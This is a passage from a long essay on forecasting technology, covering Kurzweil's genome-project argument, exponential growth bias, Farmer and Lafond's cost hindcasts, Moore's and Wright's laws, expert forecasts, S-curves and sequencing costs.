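Flyvbjerg makes a related distinction between bespoke and modular projects. In the Thought Economics interview, he says that engineers design each nuclear plant individually, and that nuclear power has some of the largest cost overruns among the 23 types of project he has studied. An airport is much easier because builders can make its corridors and gates elsewhere as repeated units and assemble them on site. Sequencing was about as modular as a large project can be, since it consisted of tens of millions of nearly identical readings.

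ITER, the international fusion experiment in southern France, resembles the nuclear plants more than it resembles genome sequencing. Its partners signed their agreement in 2006 and planned to produce the first plasma, the hot ionised gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016. They later moved the date to 2019 and then to 2025. Under a 2024 plan, research operations would start in 2034. The partners can count how many components are ready, but a reactor that is 90% built produces no plasma, unlike a genome, which is already useful when 90% of it is sequenced. The components must also fit together, so a fault in one can delay all the others. Extra money helps less than in sequencing, because a second half-built reactor wouldn't bring the first one any closer to working.

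The Human Brain Project had no countable target. In 2009 Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who later led its creation, said that scientists could build a detailed simulation of the human brain within ten years. The European Union backed the project from 2013 to 2023, at a cost of about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists criticized its direction in an open letter, and its managers later put more emphasis on shared data and computing tools. Its results included detailed brain atlases, but it ended without a simulation of a whole human brain. Neuroscientists don't agree on how much detail such a simulation would need, so nobody could have said what percentage of the work was done.

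In the 2007 talk, Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning and the amount of data about the brain were both doubling every year, and that researchers could turn the data into working simulations. If the data had kept doubling every year until the project ended in 2023, there would have been about 65,000 times as much as in 2007. Even that growth wouldn't let anyone predict when a brain will be simulated, because no one knows how much data is enough.

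ITER and the Human Brain Project show that ambition, public money and a fixed date aren't enough to make a project finish on time. We can't use them to estimate how often scientific projects fail, because they are only two cases and both are well known for their troubles.

### Is the genome only an illustration?

Kurzweil bases his law on more than the genome. In the 2007 talk, he follows the genome story with "a few dozen examples" of exponential trends. In one, telephones took 50 years to reach a quarter of the US population and mobile phones took seven. He also says that any one development is unpredictable, but that the overall effect of many is "remarkably predictable". On this reading, the genome story only illustrates how exponential growth works, and the evidence for the law comes from the other trends.

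This is a good defence of telling the story, but it rules out using the on-time finish as evidence. The genome project was a single development, and by Kurzweil's own principle single developments are unpredictable. In the same talk he also cited torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart disease drug that he said had proved very effective in early trials and was about to enter a final round costing a record $1 billion. According to a footnote in the published transcript, development stopped in 2006 because too many patients died. Kurzweil can reasonably call that bad luck with a single drug, but then he can't count the genome project's on-time finish as support for his law.

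A few dozen curves could be strong evidence if they were independent. With a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, nine independent successes would raise a 20% belief to just over 90%. But brain scanners, DNA sequencers and the internet all depend on computer chips, so their growth is partly one trend that Kurzweil counts several times. He also chose the curves himself, which raises the same problem as choosing a project afterwards. A fair test would need a broad set of technologies selected without regard to how fast they improved.

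### People do underestimate exponential growth

A better argument for the genome story is that it corrects a common mistake. People who continue an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias.

The best-known experiment is in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), by Wagenaar and Sagaria. They showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to estimate its value in 1979, the tenth year. The correct answer was about 22,000, and ninety per cent of the participants gave less than half that.

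Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, summarise earlier results with a simple model. If a series grows as e^(bx), people continue it as though it grew as e^(βbx), where β is typically below 0.2. On this model, someone who saw the sequenced share of the genome double every year would expect it to grow by about 15% a year. Starting from 1%, they would expect less than 3% after seven years, when seven doublings would have completed the project. Showing people more of the series did not improve their extrapolations.

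Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a reminder that even experienced researchers underestimate exponential dynamics. But other researchers have found the same bias with different methods, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on that one study.

Several of them used the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In another experiment, the researchers told participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then asked them to predict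 the number 15 days ahead. People who worked through the prediction in three-day steps gave final answers 173% higher than people who answered directly.

The way a forecaster presents the growth also matters:

- Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers charts of an imaginary epidemic's first 20 days and asked how many cases there would be on day 30. The volunteers' estimates were much more accurate when the charts had logarithmic scales, and close to correct for the slowest of the five epidemics.
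- In the experiment described in *Intuition and exponential growth*, some people learned that a disease was growing by 26% a day and others that it was doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer was about a million cases in both groups. The median estimate was 15,000 among those who had the percentage and 256,000 among those who had the doubling time.
- Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made much smaller errors with series that fell instead of rising.

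Given these findings, Kurzweil presents the genome project in largely the right way. He gives a doubling time, counts the doublings one by one and shows his trends on logarithmic charts. His story is a useful correction for someone who thinks a project that completed 1% of its work in seven and a half years must complete only another 1% in the next seven and a half.

However, the experiments test only whether people can work out where exponential growth leads. In most of them, the researchers decided that the growth would continue or wrote the series themselves, so there was a correct answer. A real forecaster doesn't know whether the growth will continue, and being good at compounding doesn't help with that. Lammers and colleagues even hoped that their work would help stop the growth, because people who understood it became more willing to support social distancing. The bias is a good reason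 to do the arithmetic on paper, but it doesn't show that someone who doubts the trend itself is making a mistake.

It is also unclear how many experts made the mistake about the genome. The sceptics Kurzweil describes may well have existed, but the project's planners, who were counting on faster sequencing by 1993, were not among them.

### What a low percentage can tell you

The case does show that a low percentage complete doesn't prove that a project is late. A blog post by akkartik (2007) reproduces a short account, apparently by the technology writer Robert Cringely, that explains why without relying on exponential growth. It says that completing 1% of the map was not the same as completing 1% of the task, because the task included developing the technology. The post wrongly puts the project at about 1% after nine years, but it is right about the work. The blogger objects that Cringely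 underestimates how lucky the project was to have shotgun sequencing, which reads DNA in random fragments. If luck was important, it is another explanation for the on-time finish that doesn't involve a general law.

Whether a project is late depends on how its progress compares with what the plan required by that date. The small share of the genome sequenced in the early years was therefore no sign of delay, but a low percentage doesn't show that a project is on time either. A project that is 1% complete at its halfway point may be finishing its preparations, doubling its output every year or failing. Telling these apart requires knowing how fast its output is growing, whether its method works on the parts that remain, and whether more money would speed it up.

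## How far ahead can an exponential trend be trusted?

For technologies whose costs have been falling steadily, an exponential trend is a useful guide for about a decade, as long as the forecast comes with a wide margin of error. The margin grows with each year ahead and also depends on how erratic the trend has been and how many years of data there are. For a fast but erratic technology such as DNA sequencing, a forecast of its cost seven years ahead could easily be wrong by a factor of 16. Yet a forecast of when sequencing will become a hundred times cheaper would typically be wrong by only two or three years.

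### Forecasting the past

The broadest test of such trends uses hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only data up to a past date and then compared with what happened. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polyester, beer and milk. Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute, and they included a technology mainly because somebody had published its costs. They kept only the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

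Each hindcast used only six consecutive years of a technology's costs to forecast every later year in the record. Repeating this with the six-year window moved forward one year at a time produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. Hindcasting is a harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because the forecaster can't adjust the curve to suit the later years.

The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Forecasts from the same series overlap, so their errors tend to be correlated. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by running the same procedure on simulated data. Long series also produce many more forecasts than short ones. American milk, with 79 years of costs, accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts, although giving every technology equal weight didn't change the results much. Only nine of the 53 series are long enough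 to test a forecast 20 years ahead.

Few of these technologies improved as quickly as the ones Kurzweil writes about. Thirty-nine are chemicals or metals. The five that improved quickly were transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, and only sequencing halved in cost in less than a year. None of the other 48 became cheaper by more than about 11% a year. The study is therefore good evidence about exponential trends in general but much weaker evidence about yearly doublings.

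### Why errors grow

Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that costs return to the line after an unusual year. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the effect of the shock is permanent. If a shortage of raw materials makes a product 20% more expensive, the forecast for every later year is also 20% higher. On average, this model's forecasts were more accurate than the straight line's, especially for the next few years.

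Two numbers describe each technology in this model. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of its cost. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of those yearly changes. Solar modules, or panels, had a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. (The minus sign means that the cost is falling, and the drifts below omit it.) In a typical year, modules became about 10% cheaper, but under the model, their cost would rise by 5% or more in roughly one year in six.

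To forecast the cost τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest logarithm of the cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. The forecast is uncertain by this amount:

**variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

Here m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. Six years of data contain five changes, so m was 5 in the hindcasts. The error is in the natural logarithm of the cost, so an error of 0.69 means the predicted cost was off by a factor of two.

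The formula has two parts because there are two sources of error:

- **Future shocks.** Each year adds a new shock with variance K². If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, giving K²τ after τ years.
- **A wrong drift.** The average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats any error in the drift every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is K²τ²/m.

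The two parts are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the number of yearly changes, m. With ten yearly changes, future shocks are therefore the larger source of error in forecasts less than ten years ahead. Beyond ten years, the larger source is error in the estimated drift, which amounts to error in the doubling time.

Longer records considerably reduce the expected forecast error. In a 20-year forecast for solar modules, one standard error is a factor of 4.5 with only six years of data, compared with a factor of 2.3 with the 34 years that Farmer and Lafond had.

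### What the hindcasts found

The errors grew with time in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation in the shocks. An unusually good year tends to be followed by another good one, and a bad year by another bad one, so the shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent.

They added a parameter for this to the model and chose its value, 0.63, to match the errors, which it did well over 20 years. When they instead estimated the parameter separately for each technology, the average was only 0.25, too low to explain the errors. The higher value may therefore be making up for something else the model leaves out, such as lasting changes in the rate of progress.

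Such lasting changes, called structural breaks, occur in the data. Farmer and Lafond did not try to predict or remove them, so the hindcast errors include their effects. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This conclusion is based on an average over many technologies, so a forecast for a single technology could still be far off if that technology is about to have a break.

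Using more past data also improved the forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the most that were tested in detail. If the underlying rates of progress had changed often, older data would have made the forecasts worse. The improvement is therefore decent evidence that most of these technologies progressed at a fairly stable rate.

At longer horizons, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast. The difference was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead. For longer forecasts, there was some evidence of a real difference, but it came from fewer technologies.

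Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile, which makes their future costs less certain. On average, volatility was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and this relationship accounted for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect it. They suggest that investors may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

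### The 13 technologies left out

A fifth of the original technologies showed no clear improvement. They include crude oil, petrol, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by an average of about 14% a year over the 20 years in the data. Farmer and Lafond left them out, which is reasonable if the aim is to study improving technologies. But they used the whole record to decide which ones were improving, including the years they would then forecast.

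A forecaster at the time can't know which technologies will later fail the study's test for significant improvement. Suppose a technology gets cheaper for six years and then stays at the same cost for the next ten. A forecast from the first six years would be badly wrong, but the technology might well fail the test, and Farmer and Lafond would then have excluded it along with its bad forecasts. The published errors are therefore probably somewhat too small. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis on random halves of the 53 technologies, but this doesn't measure the effect of leaving out the other 13, because none of them were in either half.

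Selecting only technologies that had improved probably affects the size of the errors less than it affects what a forecaster can conclude from them. Under the model, the size of the error doesn't depend on the drift, so a flat cost can be as predictable as a falling one. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used a similar database of 62 technologies without requiring that each one had improved. Refined sugar was among the easiest to forecast.

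If a technology's cost stops falling, a predicted milestone may never arrive, and an error bar of a few years around the date is useless. The hindcasts support the claim that if a technology keeps improving, it will probably do so at a rate fairly close to its past rate. They give much less support to the claim that a technology will keep improving after several years of falling costs.

The database also leaves out technologies that never reached the market, since they have no cost record.

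### From cost errors to date errors

The same model also gives the uncertainty in a predicted date. The table shows this uncertainty for three technologies, calculated from the drifts, volatilities and lengths of record in Farmer and Lafond. The calculations are new and ignore autocorrelation. "Drift known" includes only errors from future shocks, while "drift estimated" also includes error in the estimated trend.

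| | DNA sequencing | Transistors | Solar modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift (yearly improvement) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Volatility | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Years of data | 13 | 38 | 34 |
| Time for the cost to halve | 10 months | 17 months | 7 years |
| Median fall in cost over seven years | 360-fold | 33-fold | 2-fold |
| One standard error after seven years | factor of 16 | factor of 2 | factor of 1.5 |
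| Years until 100 times cheaper, drift known | 5.5 ± 2.3 | 9.2 ± 1.5 | 46 ± 10 |
| Same, drift estimated | 5.5 ± 2.8 | 9.2 ± 1.6 | 46 ± 16 |

For sequencing, 13 years of data give 12 yearly changes, so the bracket in the formula for a forecast seven years ahead is 7 + 49/12, or 11.1. Multiplying its square root, 3.33, by the volatility of 0.83 gives a standard error of 2.76 in the natural logarithm, which is a factor of about 16. The middle forecast is that sequencing becomes 360 times cheaper, but anything from 23 to 5,700 times cheaper is within one standard error.

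The transistor data include 37 yearly changes and are much less volatile. The same steps give an error of 0.69 in natural log terms, or a factor of two, so the range is 17 to 66 times cheaper.

The predicted time for the cost to fall a hundredfold is the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.6, divided by the drift. That gives 5.5 years for sequencing and 9.2 for transistors. If the drift is known, the standard error in the logarithm of the cost after t years is K√t. Dividing this by the drift converts it into years, because the drift is the yearly change in the logarithm. For sequencing, the result is 0.83 × √5.5 / 0.84, or 2.3 years.

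A large uncertainty about cost therefore becomes a modest uncertainty about the date. A factor of 16 is four doublings, which take just over three years at sequencing's pace. For the same reason, errors in the level have little effect on the predicted date. But a forecast that gets the date about right can still be far off on the cost in a particular year. A laboratory planning its budget for seven years from now would get little help from a forecast that could be out by a factor of 16.

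A slow trend has the opposite problem. The cost of solar modules seven years ahead is fairly predictable, but the date when they will be a hundred times cheaper is uncertain by 16 years. Most of that uncertainty is about the average rate at which the cost falls, because the expected wait of 46 years is longer than the record of past costs.

The uncertainty about a milestone's date generally depends on volatility divided by drift. Technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, roughly in proportion, so their dates are not much less certain than those of slower technologies whose milestones are equally far away. For a technology with typical volatility, the predicted date of a milestone ten years away has a standard error of about two and a half to three years if the drift is known.

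These ranges are too narrow, partly because they leave out the autocorrelation of 0.63. Including it would raise the seven-year error for sequencing from a factor of 16 to about 38, and for transistors from a factor of 2 to 2.5. The possible dates are also lopsided, because a milestone due in five and a half years can't arrive more than five and a half years early but can be late by much more than that.

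The largest omission is the choice of data. Barry, Triulzi and Magee (2017), in *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn*, reproduce improvement rates for 28 technologies that Benson and Magee calculated from other measures of performance. For solar power the rate is 9.5% a year, nearly the same as Farmer and Lafond's. For genome sequencing it is 29.3%, and at that rate a hundredfold gain takes almost 16 years instead of five and a half. The difference is several times the standard error in the table. Both rates come from real data on sequencing, and a forecaster who had seen only one would not know how different the other was.

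Barry and colleagues found a smaller disagreement in their own data on the yield of hybrid corn. Depending on the source, the yield rose by between 1.2% and 2.4% a year. At the lower rate it would double in 58 years, and at the higher rate in 29.

### Does progress depend on time or on production?

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers in this field use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time. The main alternative, Wright's law, is that cost depends on experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of making aircraft, proposed that the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles.

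Solar modules show how Moore's law and Wright's law can give different forecasts. In 2013 their production was doubling about every three years, according to Nagy and colleagues, and with a drift of 0.10 their cost fell by about 26% in that time. If production slowed to doubling every six years, the next 26% fall would still take about three years under Moore's law, but about six under Wright's law, which would put any cost milestone about twice as far away.

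Nagy and colleagues tested both laws and four other formulas on their 62 technologies, each with at least ten years of data on cost and production. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 3 after twenty, according to the trend they fitted to the errors.

One of the other formulas, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and production. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped from the comparison. When records are short, adding a factor can improve a formula's fit to past data but make its predictions worse.

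The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that if production grows exponentially and cost falls exponentially, cost also falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of production, so both laws hold. Nagy and colleagues found this pattern in almost every technology they studied. It's therefore impossible to tell from their data whether production causes the cost to fall or whether each follows its own trend.

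Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reached a similar result with 51 products. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. A real forecaster must predict production too, which adds error. They concluded that Moore's law is just as good, and more convenient, for predicting costs at a given date if production continues as usual. But if more production causes lower costs, Wright's law can also help a government estimate what it would gain by subsidising production.

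Other evidence is mixed on whether Wright's law works better than a time trend. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which Wright's law was vastly better. They also cite work by Magee and colleagues on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Causation may also run from price to production, since people buy more when prices fall. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law will do worse over long periods, because computing technology has improved faster than a constant exponential over many decades.

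Solar power may soon provide a better test of the two laws. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Growth must therefore slow before then, and when it does, the two laws will give different forecasts. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 using Moore's law, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law with plausible growth in production. They call the choice between the laws an open question.

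Anyone who uses Wright's law also has to decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 analysis of machines that make hydrogen from water, compares several defensible ways of dividing experience between countries, designs and components, and finds that they lead to substantially different forecasts even with the same learning rate.

Forecasts of launch costs also depend on how fast production is assumed to grow. *From Sputnik to Starship*, another 2026 analysis, finds that launch costs follow Wright's law closely but have fallen by more per doubling of cumulative production since about 2010. In its central forecast, the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the mass sent into orbit keeps growing as it has since 2010. A more cautious forecast uses the growth rate of the past 30 years and a more optimistic one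 uses that of the past ten, but Wright's law can't be used to determine which period is the right one.

### Do experts do better?

A forecaster could instead ask experts in the technology, but in the few direct comparisons, experts have done worse than simple models. They have done worse even though they can take into account things that a trend leaves out, such as a promising design still in the laboratory or a subsidy about to end.

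*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' and models' forecasts with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The experts had given ranges of future costs in earlier surveys, and four statistical models produced ranges using only data available at the time. The models' ranges, which were meant to have a 90% chance of including the true cost, included it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, an Italian climate research centre whose staff took part in the study.

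Both approaches were too pessimistic, with middle forecasts above the actual cost in five of the six cases. Farmer and Lafond found the opposite at long horizons, where costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market changes affected the whole energy sector in this period, so the six technologies are not really six independent tests. No forecast extended more than ten years ahead, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general.

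Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, surveyed wind specialists in 2015 and later compared their cost forecasts with actual costs. Costs by 2019–20 were lower than even their "low cost" estimates, to which they had given a 10% probability. Extrapolating the long-term trend would also have underestimated the fall, because over those five years the cost of onshore wind power fell by 35–46% for each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate.

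Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. The more consistent fault is overconfidence. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) summarise reviews of past forecasts, which find that the true value too often falls outside the range the experts gave. Meng and colleagues also found that experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 costs than the models did.

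A forecaster can't fit a trend to a new technology with no cost record, and may have to rely on experts. One promising method is to ask them about the technology itself instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 study, describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised for each site. The researchers used the answers to choose a reference class of older technologies with similar features, from which they estimated the rate of progress. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

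### The 2013 solar forecast, ten years later

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the cost of solar modules up to 2030, starting from $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and including the autocorrelation of 0.63. They expected the cost to keep falling by roughly 10% a year, and put the probability that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

The newest comparable figure, from Baumgärtner and Farmer, is a 2023 module cost of $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The 2013 method gives a middle forecast of $0.30 for 2023, with a one-standard-error range of $0.15 to $0.62. The actual cost was about 22% below the middle forecast and well inside the range. Modules reached that cost about two and a half years earlier than the trend implied.

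That is a good result for a ten-year forecast, but the test was easy to pass. Any cost between 7 cents and $1.29 would have fallen within the 95% range, so module costs could have risen by more than 50% without contradicting the forecast. The two cost figures also come from different datasets, so part of the 22% difference may be due to how cost was measured. Solar modules are only one technology, and Farmer and Lafond chose it after it had already been improving for decades.

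Modules are also only part of the cost of solar power. In 2023, the other equipment, permits and installation cost between $300 and $900 per kilowatt, depending on the country. Even free modules would have reduced the cost of building a solar plant by only 22% to 46%. These other costs have fallen at a similar rate to module prices so far, but a forecaster interested in cheap electricity has to predict them separately.

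Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar production and found that, if it stayed exponential, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They presented this more cautiously than their cost forecast, because production seemed more likely to depart from an exponential trend and they had no good way to estimate the error. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use. The production forecast will therefore be wrong by a wide margin, although the cost forecast has done well.

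## Why do some exponential trends continue and others stop?

An exponential trend in technology continues as long as engineers keep finding new methods to replace those that have reached their limits, and somebody keeps paying for the search, which tends to get more expensive. How long that will be is rarely clear from past data. The transistor counts and clock speeds of Intel's processors both grew roughly exponentially for three decades. Around 2004, clock speeds stopped rising, but transistor counts kept growing.

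### A curve with a ceiling

No physical quantity can double for ever. Solar power can't supply more than all the energy people use, and the genome project couldn't read more than 100% of the genome. The simplest model of growth towards a limit is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve with this formula:

**x(t) = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))**

C is the ceiling, r is the growth rate at the start, and t₀ is the midpoint, when x is half of C. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so x almost exactly follows the exponential C × e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the logistic curve by that exponential gives 1 − x/C, so the percentage by which the logistic curve is below the exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% below at 10% of the ceiling and 50% below at the midpoint.

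| Share of the ceiling reached | Initial doubling times since 1% | Where the exponential would be, as a share of the ceiling | Growth rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 11% | 90% |
| 50% | 6.6 | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 9.8 | 900% | 10% |
| 99% | 13.3 | 9,900% | 1% |

Suppose a quantity stands at 10 units and has been doubling every year. If its ceiling is 1,000, it is now 1% below the exponential. If its ceiling is 100,000, it is 0.01% below. Very few measurements of technology are accurate enough to distinguish these cases, but the quantity never passes 1,000 in the first and passes it in under seven years in the second.

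Even a 10% shortfall is easy to miss because it is smaller than a typical year's random change in the cost of solar modules. By the time it appears, the midpoint is only about three doubling times away. Fitting a logistic curve instead of an exponential doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster then has to estimate the ceiling, C, from the same early data.

If sequencing had followed a logistic curve that started from Kurzweil's 1% with the same initial growth rate, only half the genome would have been sequenced by the time his exponential reached 100%. The actual project also slowed as it approached its limit.

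### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil argues that exponential trends continue past such ceilings because new methods keep replacing old ones. In an exchange on the Edge website, he gives the example of vacuum tubes. When engineers could not make tubes any smaller and still keep a vacuum inside, they turned to transistors, which work on a different principle and could shrink much further.

If a new method arrives every five years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the one before, the overall level rises tenfold every five years, doubling every 18 months. On a logarithmic chart covering half a century, this would look like a straight line with ripples. If new methods start to arrive every ten years instead, the doubling time becomes three years, however quickly each method improves early on. The long-run slope depends on how often new methods appear and how much better they are,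 so extending the line means forecasting future inventions.

The economist Arnold Kling objected to Kurzweil's forecast because it lists several technologies that might replace the flat silicon chip but, according to Kling, gives no reason why they should improve at the old rate. The usual answer is that new technology has overcome every barrier to Moore's law so far, as a perspective published by the Electrochemical Society points out. Kurzweil counts five successive methods of computing, and therefore four successful transitions. That record is encouraging, but four is a small number, and computing is a favourite example of exponential progress because those transitions succeeded.

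Airliners today fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Kurzweil agrees that transport is at the top of its S-curve. He says there is little pressure to invent something faster because communication now meets many of the needs that used to require a journey. This may be true of business meetings, but it is harder to believe of freight. His explanation also makes his law of accelerating returns less useful for forecasting. If a trend can end because people no longer want more of the same, a forecaster has to predict demand as well as inventions.

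### What kept Moore's law going

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled about every year since 1959. He predicted 65,000 components by 1975. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* describes how Moore split the trend into its causes in 1975. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer components had multiplied the number per unit of area by about 32, which together gave a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning better layouts that wasted less space.

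Moore thought engineers had nearly used up the gains from clever design, so he predicted that doubling would soon take two years instead of one. That change would reduce a decade's growth from 1,024-fold to 32-fold. Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, doubts the figures, since the memory chip Moore used as his latest data point held only 16,384 bits and Intel soon withdrew it. Moore's method was still good. Extending a straight line through the data from 1959 to 1975 would have missed the slowdown, which Moore foresaw because he had examined what contributed to each part of the growth.

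Even the slower pace required more and more researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates research effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. By this measure, effort increased 18-fold from the early 1970s to 2014, while transistor density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year. Growth per unit of effort therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year.

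If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level and become less productive as quickly as it actually did, transistor density would have been growing at about 2% a year by 2014, and doubling would have taken some 36 years instead of two. This probably exaggerates the effect, because slower progress would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. Still, the exponential growth in transistors clearly depended on exponential growth in research effort, which doubled about every ten years. An industry can't sustain that growth indefinitely unless its sales grow too.

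Chip sales did grow, partly because cheaper chips found new uses and partly because, as Tuomi describes, the industry found designs that many customers could share. In the mid-1960s, manufacturers could make complex chips but struggled to think of ones that enough people would buy. Moore recalled discussions about designing and producing several hundred new types of part every week, in batches of 10 to 100. Calculators, memory chips and microprocessors then let the industry sell huge numbers of chips without designing a new one for each customer. Customers did most of the remaining design work by writing software. Revenue from these sales paid for the next generation of factories and, if Wright's law is right, the high volumes also lowered costs through experience.

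Historians and engineers also say that Moore's law helped sustain itself. November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, cites the historian David Brock, who says that the American chip industry's "technology roadmap" made the law a self-fulfilling prophecy by laying out what companies had to accomplish and when. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and testing equipment at the same time, and a supplier will invest more readily if it knows when its customers will be ready. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that Moore's law became a goal for the industry. The engineer Chris Mack, quoted by HughPickens.com in *Fifty Years of Moore's Law*, adds that companies feared falling behind their competitors.

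Tuomi disagrees, arguing that Moore's law did not drive the industry at all and that the industry's growth reflected unusual economic conditions. His best evidence is that the growth was uneven. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after the 80386 processor appeared in the mid-1980s, and only every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The slowest stretch was in the 1990s, when the industry already had its roadmap. But Intel's processors are only part of the industry, and memory chips gained transistors faster. The roadmap probably helped suppliers coordinate their work without determining how fast they progressed.

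### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it runs per second. It rose because smaller transistors can switch faster and run at a lower voltage, as Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Engineers could therefore shrink the transistors and speed up the clock without making each square millimetre of the chip any hotter.

By the early 2000s chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much, because very small transistors leak current even when switched off, so raising the clock speed made chips hotter. In October 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4.

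The industry's 2001 roadmap, written by an international group of experts, projected clock speeds of about 29 gigahertz by 2016, but desktop processors that year ran at a little over 4 gigahertz. A published target, a wealthy industry and competition could not keep the trend going once physical limits got in the way. The same roadmap process also guided transistor density, which continued to rise.

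Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, so computing power per dollar kept improving quickly for work that can be divided into many parts, such as graphics. Programs that have to run one step after another gained much less. Kurzweil could fairly call this another handover between methods, but a milestone that a forecaster had tied to clock speed would still not have been reached.

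*It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) takes this kind of substitution to its conclusion, arguing that Moore's law is a fluid idea whose definition changes as the industry evolves, and so it cannot end. This is a reasonable description of how people use the name. But the name then can't be used to predict a date, because the date formula needs one quantity that is defined the same way at the beginning and the end.

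### The price of a genome after 2003

When the Human Genome Project ended, sequencing another human genome with the same methods would still have cost tens of millions of dollars. Since 2001, NHGRI, the institute that led the project, has published the average cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. November notes that the figures leave out some related work, including part of the cost of analysing the data. But because they use roughly the same accounting throughout, they are one of the best records of a fast-moving technology.

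The table divides the record into phases and shows when a forecaster at the end of each phase would have expected the cost to reach $1,000.

| Phase | Cost at start | Cost at end | Time to halve | Forecast for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million | $7.1 million | 20 months | 2028 |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,700 | 5 months | End of 2012 |
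| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,700 | $4,200 | 4 years | 2023 |
| October 2015 to May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 5 years | Already reached |

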